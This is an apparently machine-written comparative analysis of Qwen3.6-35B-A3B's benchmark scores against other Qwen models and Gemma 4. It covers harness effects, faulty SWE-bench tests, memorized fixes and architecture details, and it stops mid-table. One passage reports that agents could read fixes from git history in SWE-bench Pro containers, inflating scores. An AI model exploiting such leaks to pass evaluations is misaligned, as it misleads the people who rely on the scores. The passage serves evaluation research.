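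AI-Radar's *Qwen Models Challenge Giants on Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports the other result, a score of 24.6 percent on the public leaderboard, with a margin of 3.2 points, in a harness called little-coder. Luck cannot explain this result, and the official limits are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since removing them added at most 11.9 points for any model Gupta and colleagues tested. The harness probably accounts for much of the rest, along with any differences in how the testers ran the model.

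Other models' scores also vary widely with the harness. Hugging Face's *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* collects scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 that range from 33.9 percent with Mini-SWE-Agent to 49.6 percent with OpenAI's own Codex CLI. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scores between 69.1 and 81.6 percent across harnesses. The harness also affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, where *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9 percent with a minimal harness and 72.7 percent with its developer's own.

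A change of harness can reverse a ranking. In Alibaba's table, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leads the older, dense Qwen3.5-27B by 9.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When Gupta and colleagues ran both models in their own harness, the dense model scored 50.8 percent and the sparse one 48.8 percent. The sparse model's score hardly changed from its published figure, while the dense model's rose by more than nine points. The margins of error are too wide to say that the dense model is better, but the sparse model's large lead in Alibaba's table does not carry over to this harness.

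### Faulty tests and leaked solutions

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, saying that some tests reject correct solutions and that models have seen some of the answers in training.

OpenAI examined the tests for 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests require a particular way of writing the solution. The tests for pylint-4551, for example, import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the description does not mention. The developers' fix for sympy-18199, for example, resolved three separate issues, but the agent receives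 a description of only one.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 percent. The 362 tasks OpenAI did not review may also have faults, but probably less serious ones, because o3 solved those tasks more reliably.

The leaks are harder to measure. The projects and their fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized about each task. All three reproduced details of some of the fixes. Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected rule for valid usernames from only the task number of another Django issue.

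Given a hint about the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the two missing lines from memory. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but in its transcript the lines come too early, before the function looks for another login field. If submitted, this code would reject some valid logins. The model had clearly seen the fix, but remembering the lines would not have been enough to solve the task.

OpenAI did not test any Qwen models for leaks, and Alibaba has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has seen some of the answers. Its score of 73.4 percent, or 367 tasks solved, does not in itself suggest that it has, because the model could have reached that score without passing any of the 82 faulty tasks.

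SWE-bench Verified can still measure progress for a model at this level. OpenAI's objection is about frontier models, whose remaining failures are increasingly on faulty tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fails 133 tasks, and at least 51 of them are not among those OpenAI found to be faulty. Tests that reject correct solutions lower every model's score, so they distort comparisons less than they distort the scores themselves. Leaks are a more serious problem for comparisons because they may help one developer's models more than another's.

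### SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual

OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its public set has 731 tasks, which usually need longer code changes than Verified tasks do. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

Alibaba reports 49.5 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a version of the public set in which it corrected some faulty tasks. It says it tested all the models in its table on this version, so their scores can be compared with one another, but not directly with results from the original set. On the original, Gupta and colleagues measured 46.7 percent, with a margin of 1.6 points. Their results for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B were also lower than Alibaba's, by 2.1 and 3.8 points respectively. The corrections probably explain at least part of these differences, although the harnesses also differ.

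Gupta and colleagues found that SWE-bench Pro also leaks answers. Its public containers still hold later versions of each project, including the fix, so an agent can find the answer by searching the project's history with an ordinary Git command. This raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9 percent. Gupta and colleagues' figure of 46.7 comes from the original containers, so it may be slightly too high.

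Even so, Pro is a useful check on the Verified score. If leaks had inflated the model's Verified score much more than other models' scores, the model should fall further behind them on Pro than on Verified. The next table shows Gupta and colleagues' results for four models in the same harness. The Terminal-Bench scores come from runs without the official limits.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
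|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6 | 46.4 | 43.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0 | 44.3 | 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6 | 43.6 | 36.2 |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is level with Claude Haiku 4.5 on both SWE-bench tests, so there is no sign that its Verified score is unusually inflated. The comparison cannot detect a leak that helped all four models equally. Gupta and colleagues also warn against using their results to rank developers, because the harness treats each family of models slightly differently.

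Alibaba reports that the model scores 67.2 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. This is 6.2 points below its score on Verified, and it shows that the model can fix bugs outside Python and outside the few projects that dominate Verified. These tasks also come from public projects, so the result does little to rule out that the model saw the solutions in training. Issues from after the model's training would be a stronger test, and SWE-rebench takes this approach by regularly refreshing its tasks.

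### Beside the best models of late 2026

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in about six months. When Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April, with weights that anyone could download, its score was close to the best from the previous summer.

The best models have since scored much higher. Gupta and colleagues measured 96.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.0, or about 483 solved tasks, compared with 367 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Opus 5.0 must therefore have passed at least 65 of the 82 tasks OpenAI considered faulty. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the solutions, so it is unclear whether part of its lead reflects better coding.

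Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solves far fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than the leading systems, even allowing for differences between versions of the benchmark. On version 2.0, GPT-5.5 reached 83.4 percent in a harness called Capy, according to *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*. Newer reports often use version 2.1, on which the highest score in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is 90.6 percent. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, since *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 40.1 percent on version 2.0 and 43.1 percent on version 2.1, and that the difference is much larger for frontier agents.

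The gap may be wider on longer work. Deep-SWE, a newer benchmark, has 113 original tasks that need much larger changes than those in SWE-bench. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77.7 percent of them and Qwen3.8-27B, a later dense model from Alibaba, solved 44.8 percent. They did not test Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Deep-SWE, but it would probably score lower than Qwen3.8-27B, since it trails the older Qwen3.6-27B on all three benchmarks they ran on both models.

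## Comparison with other Qwen models

### Qwen3.5-35B-A3B

The closest comparison is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released seven weeks before Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A user on Qwen's Hugging Face page noted that the two models have the same published architecture, so any difference in their scores probably comes from training or test settings.

Alibaba Cloud published results for both models in one table. The newer model gained most on coding and tool use:

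| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in Python projects | 70.0 | 73.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fix bugs in other programming languages | 60.3 | 67.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Do technical jobs from a command line | 40.5 | 51.5 |
| NL2Repo | Write a whole software project from a description | 20.5 | 29.4 |
| SkillsBench | Complete 78 agent tasks in the OpenCode harness | 4.4 | 28.7 |
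| MCPMark | Operate GitHub, a web browser and other services | 27.0 | 37.0 |
| QwenWebBench (rating) | Build web pages, games and graphics | 978 | 1397 |

QwenWebBench uses a rating like the one in chess. On the usual chess scale, a 419-point lead means the judge would prefer the newer model's work about 92 percent of the time. Alibaba designed the test and used an AI model as the judge, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

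Some of the 24-point gain over Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SkillsBench probably comes from handling the test harness better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 4.4 percent, or about three of the 78 tasks, while the dense Qwen3.5-27B solved about 21. On Alibaba's other percentage-scored coding-agent tests, the dense model never led by more than nine points. A score near zero often means that a model has trouble with the harness as well as the tasks. SkillsBench was run in OpenCode, and when researchers at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses, it also scored lowest in OpenCode.

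On many other tests the newer model did no better, or slightly worse:

| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer general-knowledge questions | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| C-Eval | Answer exam questions in Chinese | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions | 22.4 | 21.4 |
| TAU3-Bench | Help a simulated customer, using tools | 68.9 | 67.2 |
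| Tool Decathlon | Complete tasks across many applications | 28.7 | 26.9 |
| Claw-Eval Pass^3 | Succeed at an agent task three times out of three | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| VideoMME, with subtitles | Answer questions about videos | 86.6 | 86.6 |

Alibaba gives no margins of error, so drops of one or two points could be chance. On Claw-Eval, the average score rose from 65.4 to 68.7, so the newer model does better on a typical attempt, but it is no more likely to succeed every time.

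### What probably changed in training

The pattern suggests new post-training aimed at coding agents. Models learn most facts in pretraining, so a longer or better pretraining run would normally raise the knowledge scores too.

The dense models show the same pattern. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* and a copy of the Qwen3.6-27B model card hosted by QXA give the same architecture for both, so the change of generation can be measured a second time. The next table gives the average change in points, calculated from Alibaba's scores:

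| Kind of test | Number of tests | Sparse models, 3.5 to 3.6 | Dense models, 3.5 to 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 9 | +7.4 | +8.6 |
| Mathematics, science and short programs | 8 | +2.1 | +1.3 |
| Knowledge | 4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

The coding figures exclude QwenWebBench, which uses a different scale. Without SkillsBench, the sparse model's average gain on coding agents is 5.3 points, still far above its gain on knowledge.

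Further training can produce gains of this size without any change to the architecture. After extra training by the Huawei and Hong Kong researchers, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B beat the unmodified Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 3 to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Before this training, the newer model had led by 1.0 to 3.4 points, so their tests also confirm that Alibaba improved the model, though the improvement was small in Claude Code.

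Some of the 11-point gain on Terminal-Bench may likewise come from the harness. Alibaba used Terminus-2, in which Qwen3.5-27B scored about nine points lower than in Gupta and colleagues' harness. If Terminus-2 also lowered the older sparse model's score, the reported 40.5 understates what that model can do in a terminal.

This evidence doesn't prove that only post-training changed. Alibaba could also have continued pretraining on more code, or trained the model on answers from a larger one. It has not published the training recipe, and the one addition it mentions, training the model to use its earlier reasoning, is a narrow form of training for agents. The user who compared the specifications asked the team whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a post-trained version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but the discussion contains no answer.

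Longer reasoning is another possible cause. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B takes 15.6 seconds to begin its answer on Alibaba's service, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes about 30 seconds. With thinking off, both take three to four seconds. The newer model may therefore write more reasoning before it answers, although a slower service could also explain the longer wait.

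Differences in test settings seem to matter less. ApX, a site that collects model data, lists Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0 in Alibaba's April table. The difference is only four tasks, but it's a reason to take both models' scores from the same table.

### The dense 27B models

Comparing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a dense model of similar total size can show how much performance it loses by using only 3 billion parameters per token. Alibaba's launch post compares it with Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model from the previous generation. The sparse model scores higher on 12 of 29 language tests, mostly coding ones. Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released six days after the sparse model, is a fairer comparison because it is dense but from the same generation. This dense model scores higher than the sparse one on all 22 language tests in its model card.

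| Test | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49.5 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 51.5 | 59.3 | 41.6 | 52.5 |
| SkillsBench | 28.7 | 48.2 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| NL2Repo | 29.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 32.2 |
| Claw-Eval Pass^3 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
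| AIME 2026 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 64.7 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 70.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.4 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 28.7 |

The sparse model scores almost as well as Qwen3.6-27B on questions with short answers. Its calculated average is 1.0 point lower on the four knowledge tests and 2.1 points lower on mathematics, science and short programs. The average gap widens to 6.8 points on the nine coding-agent tests. A likely reason is that errors add up over an agent's many steps. The 10.6-point gap on Claw-Eval Pass^3, which requires the model to succeed three times in a row, is consistent with this explanation.

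Gupta and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Pro show a similar gap, 4.7 points compared with 4.0 in Alibaba's table.

The two models are closer on images and video, though the dense one leads on 17 of 22 tests. The tests where the sparse model leads include SimpleVQA, which asks factual questions about pictures (58.9 against 56.1), and two tests of reading text in images. It trails by 5.7 points on RefSpatialBench, a test of spatial reasoning.

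These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of sparsity. Qwen3.6-27B also has 64 layers instead of 40, vectors of 5,120 numbers instead of 2,048, and more attention heads. Some of its lead may come from the extra depth and width of its attention layers. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect from Qwen's earlier models. The Qwen3 sparse models needed a fifth as many active parameters as dense models to match them, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has only a ninth as many as Qwen3.6-27B.

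The largest model in the table, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has more than ten times as many total parameters as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and nearly six times as many active ones. The smaller model comes within 1.4 points of it on SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, but is six to seven points behind on SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. New training evidently closed most of the gap in agent work but not in specialist knowledge, which depends more on how much a model can store.

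The dense Qwen3.6-27B is stronger than the sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but the sparse model is cheaper and, for a single user, about two to three times faster. Artificial Analysis lists Alibaba's price for Qwen3.6-27B as $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.60 per million output tokens, about 1.6 times the price of the sparse model.

Memory use depends on the length of the text. At 4 bits the dense model needs 5 GB less, but it has 16 full-attention layers with four key-value heads each, so every token adds

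16 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes

to its KV cache, compared with 20,480 bytes for the sparse model. After about 110,000 tokens, the larger cache has used up the 5 GB advantage. A full native window takes 16 GiB of cache in the dense model and 5 GiB in the sparse one.

### Reading documents

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, November 2026) tested 45 open-weight models, including all four Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models of these sizes, on images of document pages in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The benchmark has 23,146 examples of 13 tasks that have little to do with coding, such as copying out the text, answering questions about tables, and translating a page.

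| Model | Average of 13 tasks | Layout | Table questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.0 | 41.6 | 73.6 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.9 | 46.9 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.1 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 |

Qwen3.6-27B had the highest average of all 45 models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 3.1 points lower and did no better than its predecessor, which again suggests that Alibaba concentrated on coding.

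About a third of the gap between the two Qwen3.6 models comes from the layout task. In this task, the model has to find elements such as headings, tables or captions and give the coordinates of a box around each one. Gabburo and colleagues compared the words inside the model's boxes with the words inside the correct ones. Their measure, F1, is high only if the model's boxes cover most of the right words and few wrong ones. Over all the examples together, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.463 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.601. (The layout column above averages the five languages instead, so its figures differ slightly.)

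The sparse model's boxes missed more of the right words and included more wrong ones. The gap was even wider between the Qwen3.5 models, 0.418 against 0.611, so the weakness is probably not specific to one training run. It may come from having fewer active parameters, but it does not affect every task that involves locating things. On RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can find a described object in a photograph, Alibaba reports 92.0 for the sparse model and 92.5 for the dense one.

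Another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, wrote most of the questions and reference answers. Gabburo and colleagues found that this probably favours Qwen models over others, especially where the score depends on similarity to the reference wording. This bias matters less when comparing Qwen models with each other, and even less for layout, where a separate detection program supplied the boxes.

### The Artificial Analysis index

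Artificial Analysis also combines results from several of its own tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. The firm has changed the tests and the scale several times, so scores from different versions can't be compared, even for the same model. ApX lists index values of 0.19 and 0.15 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in two settings but doesn't give the version. Comparing either value with a Qwen3.6 score from another site could make the newer model look much better or worse than it is.

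Even within one version, the choice of tests largely determines how big an improvement looks. On Alibaba's figures, an index of the nine coding-agent tests would rise by 7.4 points between the two sparse models, compared with 0.3 for an index of the four knowledge tests. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the composite to a developer who wants a coding agent.

### Qwen4-35B-A3B

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, again under the Apache 2.0 licence. It is the first open-weight model of the Qwen4 generation. The larger Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba had introduced on 16 November, is available only through its cloud service, according to Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*. The new model has the same headline size as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but differs considerably inside:

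| Feature | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Main language model | 35 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
| N-gram table | none | 20.5 billion parameters |
| Whole download | 36 billion parameters | 57 billion parameters |
| Experts per layer | 256, with 8 routed and 1 shared active | 256, with 8 routed and 1 shared active |
| Attention | Gated DeltaNet and full attention | Gated DeltaNet and sparse attention |
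| Native context window | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Thinking | on or off | extra high, high, low or off |
| Earlier reasoning | removed by default | kept by default |

Alibaba thus kept the same arrangement of experts. TechNode reports about 3 billion active parameters, while Faisal reports 3.8 billion. The two figures may cover different parts of the model.

The biggest addition is the n-gram table, a store of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, explains how it works. Suppose the model has just read "New York City", with one token for each word:

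1. The software takes the last two tokens, "York City", and the last three, "New York City".
2. It puts each sequence through eight hash functions, which turn it into eight row numbers in the table.
3. It reads the 16 rows, which have 128 numbers each, and joins them into one vector of 2,048 numbers.
4. In the second layer, learned gates decide how much of this vector to add to the model's own information about the token, before attention.

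By calculation, the table has about 160 million rows, far fewer than the number of possible three-token sequences, so some sequences must share a row. Two different sequences are unlikely to share all eight of their rows.

The choice of rows from the table depends only on the tokens, so the software can start fetching them from ordinary memory while the graphics processor is still working on the first layer. It cannot reliably load experts in advance. The rows also take up only about 4 KiB per token, whereas the eight routed experts in each of the 40 layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B take up about 2 GB in total at 16 bits.

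The table can therefore stay in ordinary memory or even on an SSD. With it on an SSD, the 4-bit versions in Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* need 20.5 to 24.7 GB for the remaining weights, about as much as a 4-bit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The complete 8-bit download is 62.3 GB.

An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests what such a table stores. DeepSeek trained a model with a similar table, called Engram, and then switched the table off. Kellogg calculates that the model's scores fell by 56 to 71 percent on tests of factual recall, 24 to 42 percent on code, and 7 to 19 percent on reading comprehension. The table probably adds less than these drops suggest, because a model trained without one would have stored more facts elsewhere. If Qwen4's table works the same way, it would help with specialist knowledge, where Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trails much larger models.

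The other major change is in attention. According to Aleinikov (2026) in *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)*, the new model uses Gated DeltaNet and Qwen Sparse Attention. It therefore keeps linear attention but replaces full attention with sparse attention, which looks at only a selection of the earlier text. This matters most in very long texts. At a million tokens, the KV cache of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would take up about 20 GiB. That model also needs YaRN to reach a million tokens, whereas Qwen4-35B-A3B handles them natively. For agent tasks, Qwen suggests allowing the new model up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, according to Unsloth. That would fill the entire native window of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

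Alibaba's main coding scores for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen4-35B-A3B come from different tests. Unsloth lists Qwen4-35B-A3B at 61.8 on DeepSWE v1.1 and 21.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.1. The Terminal-Bench score is not comparable with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 51.5, which is from version 2.0. The DeepSWE score suggests a large improvement, since Gupta and colleagues measured 44.8 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model newer than Qwen3.6-27B, although they used a different harness and possibly a different version of the test.

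Alibaba also says that Qwen4-35B-A3B beats a popular dense model of the previous generation on 10 of 12 core benchmarks, according to 凤凰网科技's news report *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat the dense Qwen3.5-27B on only 12 of 29 language tests. Alibaba chose both sets of tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Qwen4-35B-A3B performs better against the previous generation's dense models than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did.

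## Comparison with Gemma 4-31B

Gemma 4-31B is an open-weight language model that Google released in early April 2026, about two weeks before Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Alibaba's launch post names it as one of the larger dense models that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rivals. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 60 layers and 30.7 billion parameters, all of which the model uses for every token. The model takes text and images as input, and video as a series of frames. Its context window of 256K tokens is about the same as Qwen's, and both models have an Apache 2.0 licence.

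Most of Gemma's layers use sliding-window attention over only the latest 1,024 tokens. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), there are five of these local layers for each global layer, which covers the whole text. Gemma therefore has 50 local layers and 10 global ones, and Qwen also has 10 layers that can look up any earlier token. Qwen's other 30 layers use Gated DeltaNet and keep a compressed memory of everything so far, while Gemma's local layers have no direct access to anything outside their window.

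Google also released a sparse model, Gemma 4-26B-A4B, with 25.2 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters. Each layer has a shared expert and 128 others, and the router picks eight of the 128. Google designed the sparse model for speed and the 31B model for quality and as a base for further training, according to its launch post, *Gemma 4*.

### Memory and speed

Gemma 4-31B needs slightly less memory than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for its weights, but it uses about ten times as many parameters per token:

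| Measure | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 2.95 billion | 30.7 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits, text only | 69 GB | 64 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 22.5 to 24.7 GB | 19.2 GB |
| KV cache for 32K tokens at 8 bits | 0.34 GB | 1.10 GB |
| Output speed, thinking on | 135 tokens per second | 35 tokens per second |
| Output speed, thinking off | 148 tokens per second | 60 tokens per second |

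Gemma's memory figures come from the technical report. Qwen's 16-bit and cache figures are calculated from its published dimensions, and its 4-bit range covers the files kyaky compared. Gemma's 4-bit weights take less memory than Qwen's, but its larger cache cancels out the difference in long texts.

The speeds are from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs Gemma 4 31B*. Qwen is 3.9 times as fast as Gemma with thinking on and 2.5 times as fast with it off, but differences between the services running the models may affect these ratios.

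Gemma may partly offset its slower speed by writing fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) reports that the 31B model wrote 39 million tokens across the firm's full test suite, compared with 98 million for Qwen3.5-27B. The firm published this before Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also wrote 2.5 times as much as Gemma, its speed advantage with thinking on would shrink to about 1.5 times for a complete answer.

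### Alibaba's score table

Alibaba Cloud compares the models on 29 language tests. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leads Gemma 4-31B on 24 of them, Gemma leads on four, and they tie on MMLU-Pro. The table shows a selection:

| Test | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4-31B | Gemma 4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 52.0 | 17.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49.5 | 35.7 | 13.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 51.5 | 42.9 | 34.2 |
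| MCPMark (operating online services) | 37.0 | 18.1 | 14.2 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 60.1 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| VITA-Bench (everyday service requests) | 35.6 | 43.0 | 36.9 |
| TAU3-Bench (customer service) | 67.2 | 67.5 | 59.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.0 | 84.3 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 92.7 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 80.4 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
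| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.2 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 93.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 64.7 | 65.7 | 61.4 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.5 |

Qwen's average lead over Gemma 4-31B is 14.9 points on the nine coding-agent tests with percentage scores, 7.0 on other agent tests, 2.7 on mathematics, science and short programs, and 1.5 on knowledge. The knowledge lead comes entirely from C-Eval, and Gemma is slightly ahead on average on the other three knowledge tests.

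Alibaba probably took some of Gemma's scores from Google, because the figures for GPQA, AIME, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam match those on Google's model card to the decimal. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, treats a similar comparison between Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B as rough because each company supplied its own numbers. Qwen's leads on AIME and GPQA are also small. The 3.5-point lead on AIME amounts to about one of the test's 30 problems, and Artificial Analysis measured Gemma at 86 percent on GPQA, the same as Alibaba's figure for Qwen.

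Alibaba's table does not measure how much people like a model's answers, an area where Gemma is strong. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4-31B had a rating of 1451 on 19 June 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. It was the highest-rated dense open model, and the difference between its rating and the 1444 of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was within the margin of error.

### Images and video

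Alibaba gives scores for both models on 13 image and video tests, and Qwen leads on 12:

| Test | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 81.7 | 80.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 86.4 | 79.3 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 85.3 | 72.3 |
| SimpleVQA (facts about pictures) | 58.9 | 52.9 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 78.0 | 67.9 |
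| OmniDocBench 1.5 (document pages) | 89.9 | 80.1 |
| VideoMMMU (lecture videos) | 83.7 | 81.6 |

Gemma's only lead is on MMMU-Pro, where its score is again identical to Google's own.

Image resolution may explain part of Qwen's lead in reading documents and charts. Users can choose how many tokens Gemma uses to represent an image, up to 1,120. Each token covers 48 × 48 pixels, so 1,120 tokens cover an image about 1,600 pixels square, and 280 tokens cover one about 800 pixels square. In Google DeepMind's tests, reducing the number of tokens from 1,120 to 280 lowered Gemma 4-31B's score on InfographicVQA, a test of reading infographics, from 92.0 to 82.8, but lowered its MMMU-Pro score by only 1.1 points.

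Alibaba does not say which resolution setting it used for Gemma, but its OmniDocBench results suggest the low one. Google reports this test as edit distance, the proportion of the text that would need correcting. Gemma 4-31B's distance is 0.131 at high resolution and 0.201 at low resolution, which convert to scores of 86.9 and 79.9 out of 100. Alibaba reports 80.1. For Gemma 4-26B-A4B, the converted scores are 85.1 and 73.1, and Alibaba reports 74.4. Alibaba may have used a different scoring formula, but if the conversion is right, high resolution would cut Qwen's lead over Gemma 4-31B on this test from 9.8 points to 3.0.

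Qwen has a clearer advantage on long videos. Google DeepMind limits Gemma to 60 seconds of video at one frame per second, whereas Alibaba provides settings for Qwen to process videos of about an hour. Alibaba's table has no Gemma scores for its two long-video benchmarks.

### Signs of a harness mismatch

Alibaba's table puts Qwen 21.4 points ahead of Gemma on SWE-bench Verified. Google gives no SWE-bench score for Gemma in its card or technical report, so Gemma's score of 52.0 comes from Alibaba's internal harness. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* repeated the figure without an independent test.

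A capable model can look weak if the harness mishandles its tool calls. According to the technical report, Gemma writes these calls in its own notation, with special tokens around the call and around any text inside it. Qwen uses a different notation, and according to its Hugging Face card, users should start the server with a matching parser, the program that recognises the calls. With the wrong parser, the software may treat a request to edit a file as ordinary text and never make the edit.

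Gemma's results also depend on how the harness handles the model's earlier reasoning. Google DeepMind advises developers to keep that reasoning between tool calls and remove it before the user's next message, so a harness that removed it after every call would put Gemma at a disadvantage. Alibaba does not say how its harness dealt with either issue.

Gemma 4-26B-A4B's scores are the main reason to suspect a problem. On Terminal-Bench, which Alibaba ran in the public harness Terminus-2, this sparse model scores 80 percent as high as the dense Gemma 4-31B. On SWE-bench Verified, which Alibaba ran in its internal harness, it scores only a third as high. It does nearly as well as the dense model on LiveCodeBench, which requires programming but no tools, so weaker programming skill is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

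Part of the drop is probably real. In Google's own tests, the sparse Gemma scores 14.0 on Terminal-Bench Hard, a harder set of terminal tasks, and the dense one scores 36.0. Google had a strong incentive to set up the tools correctly, so the sparse Gemma seems to be a much weaker agent.

Another experiment shows how much a mismatch can affect results. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested GLM 5.1 on 350 software issues with two versions of an adapter, the code that links a harness to the benchmark. With a minimal adapter, the model solved 19.3 percent of the issues, and the grading software could not apply its patch for 69.1 percent. With a full adapter, the model solved 71.2 percent.

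Even when the connection works, harnesses suit some models better than others. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-Flash, Alibaba's API version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its score ranged from 38.5 percent in the GenericAgent harness to 62.8 percent in Hermes Agent. GLM 5.1 led it by 24.4 points in GenericAgent and 10.3 in Hermes Agent. Lewis similarly found that the harness changes that added 29 solved tasks for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B added only 9 for NVIDIA's Nemotron.

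### Both models in the same coding tools

Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* provides a more direct check. It lists SWE-bench Verified results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4-31B in three widely available harnesses:

| Harness | Qwen score | Gemma score | Qwen time per task | Gemma time per task |
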